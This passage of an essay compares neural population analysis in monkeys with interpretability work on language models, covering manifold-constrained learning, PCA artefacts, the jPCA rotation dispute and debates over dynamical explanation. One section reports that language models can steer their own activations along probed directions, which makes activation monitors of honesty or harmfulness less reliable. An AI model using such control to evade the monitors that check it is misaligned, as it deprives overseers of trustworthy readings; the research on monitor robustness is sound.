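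In 2018, the group behind the original experiment compared such strategies in 48 within-manifold experiments with three monkeys. They calculated the activity each strategy would produce within the limits on firing rates, and found that the monkeys mostly reassigned old patterns. The Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) reports that the patterns for a given movement changed, but the overall repertoire stayed largely the same. The monkeys also remained slower than with the original mapping, by about as much as expected from reassigning old patterns. This gave them a reason to expand the repertoire, but the group saw no larger changes even in sessions where the monkeys had more to gain.

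These experiments lasted an hour or two. Sadtler and colleagues had suggested that outside-manifold learning might take several days, as learning a skill often does. In an experiment published in 2019, the group gave monkeys that long to learn, and new patterns of activity emerged. Because the researchers knew how every pattern moved the cursor, they could show that the new patterns caused the improvement in control.

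Learning can also change the activity behind a task that the animal already knows. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that after an animal learned a new mapping and returned to the familiar one, its activity suited the new mapping better than it had before learning, yet it performed the familiar task just as well. An interface like the one in the 2014 experiment makes this possible because it turns ten factors into two velocities, so activity can change in eight dimensions without affecting the cursor.

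### Running a trajectory backwards

*Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025) examines the order of activity patterns, whereas the experiments above tested which patterns the neurons could produce. The researchers challenged monkeys to violate the natural time courses of activity in their motor cortex, in one case by reversing a time course. The neurons already produce every pattern on the reversed path, so the shape of the manifold gives no reason to expect difficulty.

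The connections do give a reason. One can write the change in a network's state as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) + I$$

where $F$ is the push that the network's own connections give the state $x$, and $I$ is input from elsewhere. Suppose a trajectory arises with no input. Following it backwards at the same speed requires $dx/dt = -F(x)$ at every point, and therefore $I = -2F(x)$. The input has to cancel the network's push and then supply an equal push the other way, and it has to do so all along the path. If the brain can't easily arrange such an input, the path will run in one direction only.

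In a commentary on the work, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) describes the result as evidence that the time courses of population activity cannot change rapidly. The University of Pittsburgh's title, *neural population activity is a one way highway*, is stronger. The word "rapidly" seems important because several days of practice did produce new patterns in the 2019 experiment, and that much practice might also make a reversed path possible.

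### How connections could produce the limits

The two neurons can also illustrate why leaving a manifold might be hard. Suppose a command signal $s$ from elsewhere in the brain drives both of them:

$$r_1 = 20 + a_1 s, \qquad r_2 = 20 + a_2 s$$

with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. Changing $s$ moves the activity along the line. To master the reversed mapping, the brain only has to send −10 where it used to send 10, and both connections can stay as they are. To master the difference mapping, it has to change a connection. With $a_2 = -1$, for example, a command of 10 would produce the pattern (30, 10).

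Changing the connections could be slow because it takes a lot of synaptic change, as it did in Wärnberg and Kumar's spiking networks.

The brain might also lack the information it needs to change the right connections. Under the difference mapping, the velocity is $(a_1 - a_2)s/2$, so one connection has to become stronger and the other weaker. This requires different feedback for each neuron. If both receive the same error signal and adjust by the same amount, $a_1 - a_2$ stays at zero, and so does the velocity, regardless of practice.

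Feedback plays a similar role in the model from *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*. The network has to learn the feedback signal that guides changes in its recurrent connections, and this can account for the difference between within-manifold and outside-manifold learning. The recurrent connections change even when the activity stays on the manifold, so a stable manifold does not imply stable synapses.

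*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes another simulated network that reached for eight targets. It too made larger errors after outside-manifold changes, but its performance, unlike the monkeys', was not disrupted by rotating the activity within the manifold. Both kinds of change disrupted the monkeys' performance equally at first, but the monkeys recovered from one kind better than the other.

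### Do the results favour the Hopfieldian view?

Sadtler and colleagues suggest that patterns shared across units may be better candidates than single neurons for the basic elements of voluntary control. A Hopfieldian can reasonably welcome this, because the manifold predicted, without a wiring diagram, which mappings the monkeys would learn.

The experiments also suggest that simple laboratory tasks are not the only reason neural activity looks low-dimensional, as *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* worries they may be. A task with eight targets on a flat screen is simple, and a richer one would probably have revealed more dimensions. But if the task were the only reason, the monkeys should have readily produced new combinations of neural activity once the task rewarded them, and they did not.

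When researchers explain the manifold, however, they turn to circuits. Sadtler and colleagues write that the shared patterns "presumably" reflect constraints from the underlying circuitry. Byron Yu, one of the group's leaders, gave a similar explanation to Quanta Magazine (2018). *Structural constraints on learning in the neural network* (Martinez and Wang, 2015) describes the finding as one about the network's structure. In Barack and Krakauer's terms, the manifold is then a first-level explainer of learning and the circuitry a second-level one. A Sherringtonian could object that the manifold only summarizes what the connections allow, and that the connections are what limit the monkey's learning.

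The experiments cannot show what limits outside-manifold learning, because the researchers changed the decoder and neither measured nor altered the wiring. The limit could come from connections among the recorded neurons, from their inputs, or from the feedback that guides learning. A circuit experiment might distinguish these possibilities. For example, if poor feedback is the limit, giving each neuron its own error signal should speed up outside-manifold learning.

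The results also complicate the idea, from Perich and colleagues, that a manifold consists of the states a population *could* visit. A population can do more after a week than in two hours, so such a manifold needs a timescale. To predict which new patterns will appear by the end of the week, a researcher would need a theory of how practice changes the connections, as well as the manifold measured at the start.

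The results are also limited as evidence for Barack and Krakauer's claim about cognition, because the monkeys were learning to move a cursor. Sadtler and colleagues suggest only that similar constraints may apply to cognitive processes.

### Neurofeedback for language models

In neurofeedback, people see a score computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. Someone afraid of spiders might look at a picture of one and try to lower a "fear score". Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*.

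They first chose a direction, or axis, in the residual stream at one layer. They then ran the model on short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour, averaged its activations over each sentence, and measured how far the average extended along the axis. Sentences above the median got one label and the rest got the other:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \bar{h} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

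Here $w$ is the axis, $\bar{h}$ the averaged activation and $\theta$ the median. The prompt gave the model up to 256 sentences with their labels. It described the label as a score of the activation of "your brain" but did not explain which axis it came from. The model then did one of three tasks:

- **Reporting:** predict the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control:** write a sentence that imitates a given label, so that the activations move in the corresponding direction.
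- **Implicit control:** imitate a given label while processing a sentence that the researchers had picked at random.

One axis, found by logistic regression, was the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, ranging from the first, along which activations varied most, to the 512th. Most of the components had no clear meaning.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reporting improved with more examples. It was best for the morality axis and better for early components than for late ones, but on every axis it fell well short of a classifier with full access to the activations. Llama could also shift its activations most along the morality axis, and further along the second component than the 512th. This control was much weaker when the model could not choose its own words. It was generally stronger in larger models and later layers.

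Ji-An and colleagues also measured how selective the control was by dividing a prompt's effect on the target component by its average effect across components. This ratio was above 1 for the tested components up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th. They concluded that the model's "metacognitively controllable space" has between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than the thousands of entries in its residual stream.

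This rough figure depends on seven components and a threshold that the researchers chose. They computed the components from only 600 sentences, which can yield at most 599 components with any variation, so the 512th may reflect the particular sentences more than the model. Early components also responded to many different prompts. A prompt aimed at one of them usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other axes did.

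### Monitoring or reading?

A model might do well on these tasks without monitoring its activations. On the morality axis, most sentences with one label describe acceptable behaviour and most with the other describe unacceptable behaviour, so the model could pick up the pattern from the text, as a person reading the same prompt could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments do not ensure "privileged access" to the internal state, and so do not rule out superficial mechanisms as an alternative to genuine control.

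One way to test whether a model monitors its internal state is to change that state directly. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers did this with Gemma and Llama models. They reasoned that the reported label should shift if the model monitors its state and stay the same if it relies on surface patterns. They found a causal link between the states and the reports, which they call preliminary evidence of monitoring. It is hard to draw a stronger conclusion, because a model computes its answer from its activations, so changing them could alter how it interprets the sentence and therefore which label it reports.

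The activations shift whichever explanation is right, and this matters for the methods that Zou and colleagues introduced. A monitor that scores honesty or harmfulness along a fixed direction is less reliable if examples in the prompt can move the model's state along that direction. Ji-An and colleagues recommend monitoring directions that are harder for models to control.

### How similar are the monkeys and the models?

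Ji-An and colleagues compare their controllable space with the manifold that Sadtler and colleagues found. Both groups picked a direction in state space, tied a signal to it, and found that the directions along which activity normally varies were easier to control. The controllable directions were only a small part of the state space in both studies.

The monkey experiment separates the possible causes better than the language-model experiment. Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of mapping for initial difficulty and for the changes required of single units, so the mappings differed mainly in their relation to the manifold. The axes in the language models differed in both meaning and variance. Variation also declined gradually across the components, with no boundary between inside and outside the manifold.

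Under explicit control, a model can also produce the "moral" activations by writing a moral sentence and then processing it. This is a bit like a monkey moving the cursor by waving its arm, but Sadtler and colleagues checked that the monkeys' hands barely moved. Implicit control is closer to what the monkeys did, and its effects were smaller.

The monkeys could watch the cursor respond and try again over hundreds of trials, while the models saw labels for earlier sentences, made one attempt and got no feedback on it. The models' weights also stayed fixed, whereas a monkey's synapses can change within hours. Ji-An and colleagues note that animals and people have learned to control single neurons, and that such experiments typically run long enough for lasting synaptic changes to matter. They suggest repeating neurofeedback experiments in animals given a drug that blocks these changes. If within-manifold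 learning only reassigns existing patterns, as in-context learning might, it should largely persist under the drug.

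## When does population analysis mislead?

Sadtler and colleagues checked their manifold by rewarding monkeys for producing activity outside it. Most studies of neural populations have no such check and rely on the patterns that principal component analysis or a similar method finds in a recording. These methods find some pattern in almost any data.

### Waves that no neuron produces

Suppose three neurons fire in turn. Each neuron's firing rate rises and falls once, and only the timing of the peak differs. The table gives their firing rates above baseline and their scores on the first two principal components, measured from the resting state.

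| Time | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.45 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.65 | −1.41 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.71 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first component is a weighted sum of the three neurons' activity, and it rises and falls as they do. The second is proportional to the difference between A and C, and it traces one full cycle of a wave, although no neuron oscillates. The two components capture 95% of the variation, and plotting one against the other gives a loop.

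An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains where such waves come from. Let $z(t)$ be a response that all the neurons share. If neuron $i$ has strength $a_i$ and responds earlier than the others by a short time $\tau_i$, then

$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

where $z'$ is the rate of change of $z$. When $z$ is a single bump, $z'$ is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so the analysis finds a second component that looks like a wave. The time shifts may be an accident of the experiment. Researchers often pool neurons from different sessions, and an animal's self-timed responses start a little earlier in some sessions than in others. In one working-memory dataset, the second and third components related to the decision looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and the paper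 treats them as likely artefacts.

Shinn (2023) described the general problem in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that oscillating components appear when signals are smooth in time or space, as almost all neural recordings are, or when they are shifted copies of one another. They also show that the components reveal little about the data behind them, since a single cloud of points, several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components.

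Even chance can produce an elegant curve. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) simulated 1,000 random steps in a space of 10,000 dimensions. The position along the $k$-th component closely followed

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

where $t$ is the step, $n$ is the total number of steps and $\lambda_k$ sets the size of the wave. The first component completes half a cycle and the second a full one, so plotting them against each other gives a smooth parabola.

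Each layer of a transformer adds something to the residual stream, so a smooth curve in a plot of principal components could come from activations that follow a random walk from layer to layer. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in that case the researcher has found no pattern in how the model processes the activations. Before interpreting the curve as evidence of a computation, a researcher should compare it with what random updates of the same size would produce.

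Principal component analysis can also miss real structure, such as the curved surface of a bowl-shaped manifold. Non-linear methods can find such a surface (Chung and Abbott, 2021, *Neural population geometry*), but many assume a simple topology and can fail on complicated shapes. Researchers found the ring of the mammalian head-direction system using a technique designed to detect features such as loops.

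### The dispute over rotations in motor cortex

A loop like the one in the three-neuron example is at the centre of a long dispute. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues reported that the state of monkeys' motor cortex rotated in the same direction during every reach, even when the monkeys reached in opposite directions. They concluded that motor cortex acts as a dynamical system, in which the current state determines what happens next, rather than as a set of neurons that each represent some feature of the movement.

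Their method, jPCA, takes the first six principal components and fits the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Mx, \qquad \text{for example} \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With this $M$, a state at (1, 0) changes at the rate (0, $\omega$). The change is at right angles to the state, so the state circles the origin at speed $\omega$. jPCA then plots the activity in the plane where the rotation is strongest.

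Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalyzed data published by Churchland's group, covering 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They sorted the neurons by when their average activity peaked, and found that activity passed through the population in roughly the same order for every kind of reach. They then averaged the activity of the early, middle and late thirds of the population separately and plotted the three averages against one another, which produced curves much like those from jPCA.

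To test whether this order was enough, they simulated neurons that had nothing else in common with motor cortex. Each neuron fired a single bump of random height, slightly later than the neuron before it. At first jPCA returned noise, because by default it subtracts each neuron's average across conditions, and the simulated responses were so similar across conditions that little remained. When half of the conditions started later, jPCA produced circles. It produced none when all the neurons peaked together, even with different starting times.

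Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to turn the real recordings into a figure of eight. The fit carried over, to some extent, to reaches left out of the regression, but nobody would conclude from this that motor cortex computes with figures of eight. They point out that neurons may fire in a fixed order because they are connected, because they share an input, or because they belong to different stages of processing. jPCA would find rotations even in combined data from different monkeys, whose neurons cannot form one system.

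Churchland and colleagues foresaw that their method, jPCA, might find trivial rotations, so they compared their results with shuffled data. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* reports that another group found these shuffles could not separate the dynamical explanation from a model in which neurons simply represent the movement, and so designed a stricter control. The paper also describes a later, more complex control, which confirmed that the dynamical structure was not a by-product of simpler features of the data. These controls answer the objection that jPCA invents the rotations, but they do not show what the rotations do.

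Neural activity can also be both a firing sequence and the product of a dynamical system. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports strong rotations in a trained recurrent network and, in line with Lebedev and colleagues, calls them a by-product of sequential activity. But the network is a dynamical system, and its recurrent connections help produce the sequence.

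Rotations alone establish little more than a consistent order of firing. Tests that do not look for rotations give better evidence for the dynamical account. If a system receives no outside input, each state has only one possible next step, so its trajectory cannot cross itself. Chung and Abbott describe a measure, called tangling, of how close trajectories come to crossing. When monkeys performed a cycling movement, tangling was much lower in motor cortex than in primary sensory cortex or the muscles, as expected if motor cortex generates the movement and the others respond to it. A plain firing sequence can also avoid crossing itself, so the difference between the areas is more informative than the low value in motor cortex. The monkeys' difficulty in reversing their neural time courses through a brain-computer interface also supports the dynamical account.

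### How many dimensions does the brain use?

The design of an experiment can make neural activity look low-dimensional. Suppose a monkey reaches for eight targets and a researcher averages each neuron's firing over the whole of each reach. The data are then eight points, which span at most seven dimensions, however many neurons the researcher recorded. Recording only thirty neurons would also limit the data to at most thirty dimensions. Dyer and Kording note that neuroscientists often use simple tasks to make neural activity simpler, whereas animals in the wild switch between many tasks.

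In 2019, Stringer and colleagues published a test with far more neurons and stimuli, *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in mice viewing 2,800 natural images. The variance along the $n$-th principal component fell roughly as $1/n$, so the hundredth component had about a hundredth of the variance of the first. They found no component beyond which only noise remained.

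Stringer and colleagues also proved that the variance cannot fall much more slowly than this if the neural code is smooth. With a slower decline, a tiny change in the image could alter the response drastically. For images that vary in only $d$ ways, the variance has to fall faster than

$$n^{-(1 + 2/d)}$$

With $d = 4$ the exponent is −1.5, and the hundredth component can have only about a thousandth of the variance of the first. When the researchers showed the mice simplified images, the variance did fall faster across components. So some of the low dimensionality in earlier experiments probably came from their stimuli.

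In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling of dimensionality with neuron number* (2024), Manley and colleagues found that the number of dimensions they could reliably detect kept growing, without levelling off, as they included more of the mouse cortex. But half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions, which were correlated with the animal's behaviour. The remaining dimensions had no immediate link to behaviour or sensory input.

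Keeping only the largest 16 dimensions would give a good summary of the mouse's visible behavior but discard half of the variance. Nobody knows what the discarded half is for. It could include memories or plans that the experiment did not measure, or activity with no function.

These results are evidence against treating a plot of two or three components as a picture of the whole computation. They do not refute the Hopfieldian view, which does not require neural spaces to be low-dimensional. Barack and Krakauer's main example depends on prefrontal activity having as many dimensions as the task allows. Also, both studies behind these results measured embedding dimensionality, so the intrinsic dimensionality could still be low.

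### Large components and important ones

Artificial networks allow a cleaner test of whether the largest components matter most, because researchers can decide what the network has to compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to report several features of an input, made each feature equally important to the task, and checked that the networks learned all of them well. The features still took up very different shares of the variance in the networks' activations. Features that were simpler to compute, or that the networks learned earlier, tended to take up more.

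A layer with two units shows how population analysis can mislead. Suppose the first unit is 3 for friendly text and −3 for unfriendly text, and the second is 1 for honest text and −1 for dishonest text. If the two properties vary independently, friendliness accounts for 90% of the variance and honesty for 10%, so the first principal component contains only friendliness. But a later layer can recover both properties perfectly, and it can make them matter equally to the output by giving the second unit three times the weight of the first.

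Linear Artificial Tomography, the method of Zou and colleagues, reduces this risk by comparing prompts that differ in little besides the concept. If the prompts have the same tone, every difference is (0, 2) and the method finds honesty. But suppose the honest prompts also happen to be friendlier. Every difference is then (6, 2), and the reading vector is (0.95, 0.32), which is mostly tone. The scores come out as follows:

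| Text | State | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and friendly | (3, 1) | 3.2 |
| Dishonest and friendly | (3, −1) | 2.5 |
| Honest and unfriendly | (−3, 1) | −2.5 |
| Dishonest and unfriendly | (−3, −1) | −3.2 |

Suppose a vector meant to represent honesty is computed from prompts in which the honest examples are also friendly and the dishonest ones unfriendly. The vector would separate these prompts perfectly, but it would give a friendly lie a much higher honesty score than an unfriendly truth. Adding it to the activations would change tone three times as much as honesty. Prompts in which tone and honesty vary separately would reveal the mistake, whereas more prompts of the original kind would not.

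Lampinen and colleagues discuss what these biases mean for neuroscience in *Representation biases: will we achieve complete understanding by analyzing representations?* (2025). They argue that common analyses can distort our view of a system by overstating its simple features. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The computation is orderly, but an observer can learn almost nothing from the encrypted patterns about what they represent.

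### Interventions that open an unused pathway

Changing the activity and watching the behaviour seems a safer test than measuring variance. In a common version for language models, a researcher takes the part of the state that lies along some direction in one run and puts it into another run. If the output changes to match the first run, the direction apparently carries the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda challenged this reasoning in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

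Consider a network that receives a number and repeats it, using three hidden units:

- The *working* unit holds the number, and the output reads it with a weight of 1.
- The *idle* unit also holds the number, but the output ignores it.
- The *dormant* unit is always 0, although the output would read it with a weight of 2.

An input of 1 gives the state (1, 1, 0) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 5, 0) and an output of 5. The direction $v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ combines the idle and dormant units and leaves out the working one. Copying the component along $v$ from the second run into the first adds (0, 2, 2) and produces the state (1, 3, 2). The output is then 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. But the working unit still holds 1, and the change reached the output through the dormant unit, which is never active in normal use.

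The four tests that Zou and colleagues proposed would not expose the error. The component along $v$ predicts the input, because the idle unit does. Adding to it changes the output. Removing it from (1, 1, 0) leaves (1, 0.5, −0.5), which reduces the output to 0, and restoring it reverses the change. Copying the two parts of $v$ separately does expose the error. Neither copy changes the output, because the output does not depend on the idle unit and the dormant unit is 0 in both runs.

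Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in language models, both when the models recalled facts and when they had to work out which person in a sentence receives something. In the second task they also presented a successful intervention, where earlier work on the model's circuit had indicated where to look. Knowing the connections helped them show that the direction was the right one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in January 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions, but said the examples had moved the field forward.

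Later work kept part of both positions. In 2025, Grant, Han and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside the model's normal range. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. Others activate hidden pathways and change the behaviour for the wrong reason. They proposed a training penalty that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones, which makes harmful departures less likely but does not rule them out.

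The same caution applies to steering. A vector that makes a model more honest may be useful whichever pathway it acts through, but it is evidence about how the model normally produces honest answers only if the states it produces resemble ones that occur without it.

### A chip that neuroscience could not explain

A Sherringtonian might take all this as a reason to go back to cells and connections. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested methods from both traditions on a simulated MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record all 3,510 transistors without noise, and engineers already knew how the chip worked.

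"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip running video games, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain lesions. Removing certain transistors stopped only one of the games. These transistors carry out simple operations that many programs can use, such as steps in adding numbers, so it would be misleading to call the ones that stopped Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". Some transistors also appeared to be tuned to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although this was not their function. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into types by their connections but didn't reveal what the circuits computed.

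Jonas and Kording's population analysis also failed to explain how the chip ran a game. They reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few dimensions, and some of these matched real signals, such as the clock that synchronises the chip's operations. They could recognise these signals because they already knew the chip's design.

A chip differs from a brain in ways that may make the test unfair. It has little redundancy, so losing one transistor can stop it working, whereas a brain constantly loses single cells and keeps working. The chip's activity also follows a clock. But the chip is far simpler than a brain, and the researchers had much better data than any neuroscientist has, so the failure is hard to dismiss.

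The methods failed here more than either kind of explanation did. The chip has an excellent circuit explanation, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form adders and registers, but lesioning and wiring analysis did not reveal it. Likewise, a misleading plot of principal components does not show that a system has no good state-space explanation.

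## Is a trajectory through neural space an explanation?

Suppose a neuroscientist has avoided these errors. She knows exactly how a neural population's state moves before and during a reach, and she has an equation that gives the next state from the current one. Philosophers of science disagree about whether she has explained the reach or only described what the neurons did. The answer matters for Barack and Krakauer because they treat neural spaces and the movements through them as first-level explainers of cognition.

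### Mechanists and dynamicists

For a mechanist, explaining something means describing the parts that produce it, what they do and how they are organised. A neuron's spike is a standard example. When the input is strong enough, sodium channels open and sodium ions rush into the cell, which raises the voltage across its membrane. Potassium channels then open, potassium ions flow out and the voltage falls.

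In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) apply the same standard to equations. They argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. The full requirement, which Ross (2015) quotes in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, is that the model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between components. A model that fails this test may predict well, but it only redescribes the phenomenon. The mapping can be partial. In another paper, Kaplan requires only that at least one variable correspond to a real component, and adds that more relevant detail makes a better explanation.

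Dynamicists think an equation for a whole system can explain its behaviour without any such mapping. In 1995 Tim van Gelder argued that dynamical systems theory describes the mind better than computation and representation do. Chemero and Silberstein wrote in 2008 that models are "sufficient as explanations" if they describe what happened accurately and predict what would have happened in other circumstances. Their view resembles the older covering-law account, in which one explains an event by deducing it from laws of nature and prior conditions, as Newton did for the moon's motion.

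The usual objection is that a prediction need not be an explanation. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it.

### The case of the two index fingers

Both sides test their views on an experiment in which a person wags both index fingers in a steady rhythm. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers point inward together and then outward together. In the anti-phase pattern, they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. People can keep up either pattern at low speed, but at high speed their fingers settle into the in-phase one.

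Haken, Kelso and Bunz published a model of this in 1985:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the relative phase, or how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for the in-phase pattern and $\pi$ (180°) for the anti-phase pattern. Both $a$ and $b$ are positive, and the ratio $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up.

Both sines are zero at $\phi = 0$ and at $\phi = \pi$, so either pattern continues if nothing disturbs it. To see whether the anti-phase pattern survives a disturbance, let $\phi = \pi + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. Then $\sin\phi \approx -\delta$ and $\sin 2\phi \approx 2\delta$, which gives

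$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx (a - 4b)\,\delta$$

The deviation shrinks if $4b$ is greater than $a$ and grows if $4b$ is smaller, so the anti-phase pattern loses its stability when $b/a$ falls below 1/4. Near the in-phase pattern, the same steps give $-(a + 4b)\,\delta$, so the deviation always shrinks.

The model predicts that someone who starts slowly in anti-phase and speeds up will switch to the in-phase pattern. They will not switch back when they slow down, because the in-phase pattern is still stable. The model also predicts slower recovery from small deviations as the switch approaches. With $a = 1$, a small deviation from anti-phase fades at a rate of 3 when $b = 1$ but only 0.2 when $b = 0.3$, so recovery takes fifteen times as long just before the pattern breaks down. *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science* (Lamb and Chemero, 2014) reports that experimenters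 have observed both the failure to switch back and the slower recovery.

The equation has no variable for a neuron, a muscle or a joint. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, points out that $\phi$ and $b/a$ both refer to observable features of the movement. Variants of the model describe walking animals, speech and the coordination of two people, but the equation gives no way to tell in advance which systems it will fit. A description of the nerves and muscles would probably make this possible. The fall in $b/a$ with speed is also an assumption of the model.

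Kelso and his colleagues later connected the finger patterns to activity in the motor cortex, which Kaplan and Craver took as a sign that even Kelso saw the need for a mechanism. Lamb and Chemero call this the "Scott Freaking Kelso Argument" and reject it. Kelso's later model represents the cortex as a continuous sheet over which activity spreads in waves, with the auditory, motor and sensorimotor areas as irregular patches. Lamb and Chemero argue that a mechanism needs separable parts with mostly linear interactions, and that these patches affect one another too strongly to count as such parts.

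But the patches correspond to brain areas, and their interactions to causal influences, which is all Kaplan's minimal version requires. Lamb and Chemero acknowledge that many scientists call any such mapping a mechanism, and do not object to that usage. So the dispute over the later model is mostly about the word "mechanism", but the dispute over the original equation is more substantial because that equation has no patches to map.

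### Equations that describe mechanisms

Zednik thinks the finger model has misled philosophers about dynamical explanation in general. He discusses two other models that use the same mathematics to describe mechanisms, one of infants who keep reaching towards the wrong place and one of a simple artificial agent that sorts objects into categories. Differential equations may be especially suitable when a mechanism's parts are spread across the brain, the body and the surroundings and continually affect one another. *Moving parts* (2015) likewise argues that dynamical models explain by describing mechanisms, and adds that they help researchers discover them. The ring attractor model, whose variables stand for cells and whose weights stand for connections, helped researchers discover the mechanism behind the fly's compass.

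David Barack took a different middle position shortly before his paper with Krakauer. In *Mental kinematics* (Barack, 2020), he uses the task in which a monkey judges the direction of moving dots. A simple model of a neuron that accumulates the evidence is

$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + wr + I$$

where $r$ is the firing rate, $I$ the input, $w$ the strength of the feedback and $\tau$ a time constant. If $w = 1$, the feedback exactly cancels the decay and the rate adds up all the evidence so far. If $w = 0.9$, a tenth of the decay remains, and the neuron gradually forgets evidence over a period of about $10\tau$.

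Barack argues that such a model describes a "neurodynamical system", which consists of changing properties such as firing rates. Like a mechanism, the system helps to make up the monkey's ability and to produce its decisions. But it is not a mechanism in the usual sense, because mechanists pick out parts by physical properties such as location and shape, so he calls these explanations "pseudomechanistic". A mechanist could object that $w$ is the strength of a synapse, so even this simple equation includes a physical part.

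### Showing why details do not matter

Ross argues that Kaplan and Craver's requirement would rule out a successful explanation in neuroscience. In 1948 Hodgkin injected current into single crab neurons and sorted them by their responses. Class I neurons start firing slowly and speed up smoothly as the current increases. Class II neurons start at a higher current, and their firing rate then changes little. Biologists have since found class I neurons in crustaceans, in rats and throughout the mammalian cortex, although these cells differ greatly in their molecules. For example, there are over 100 types of potassium channel, and one neuron typically has more than a dozen types of channel.

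In 1986 Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a whole family of models, all of which go from rest to firing in the same way, can be transformed into one equation:

$$\theta' = (1 - \cos\theta) + (1 + \cos\theta)\,r$$

Here $\theta$ is a position on a circle, $\theta'$ is its rate of change, and each full turn is one spike. This time $r$ is the input, measured from the threshold for firing. If $r$ is negative, $\theta$ settles at a resting point. If $r$ is positive, the right-hand side is always positive, so $\theta$ keeps going round. Each turn takes $\pi/\sqrt{r}$, so the firing rate is $\sqrt{r}/\pi$. This rate rises smoothly from zero as the input increases, as it does in class I neurons.

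The variable $\theta$ stands for the neuron's overall activity and does not correspond to any channel or ion. Ross still thinks neuroscientists have an explanation, because they are asking why so many different cells behave alike. A physiologist would explain why one rat neuron fires as it does by describing its channels, but this would not explain the similarity, since the next cell has different channels. The proof explains the similarity by showing that these differences do not affect the behavior the cells share. Ross allows that the equation alone might only describe the firing, so the proof is essential to the explanation.

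A mechanist can reply that the derivation starts from models of individual neurons, which include channels. This seems right, so someone has to study the details before anyone can safely ignore them.

The rank-one networks described earlier fit this pattern, since the derivation of their equation shows which wiring changes make no difference. A similar argument applies to the fingers. If the two fingers are alike, swapping them only reverses the sign of $\phi$, and $\phi$ starts again after a full cycle. Any smooth equation with these two properties is a sum of terms in $\sin\phi$, $\sin 2\phi$, $\sin 3\phi$ and so on. The first term alone would make only the in-phase pattern stable, and the second alone would make both patterns stable at every speed. Together they are the simplest combination that allows the switch. This is some reason to expect the same equation for a pair of fingers and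 a pair of people, though it does not explain why $b/a$ depends on speed.

### What would change if a variable changed?

James Woodward's interventionist theory, set out in 2003, offers a more practical test. An explanation has to cite factors that would change the outcome if they were changed. The barometer's reading does not explain a storm, because moving the needle does not bring one on. Mechanists can accept this test too, and Ross notes that Kaplan and Craver rely on Woodward to explain what a causal mechanism is.

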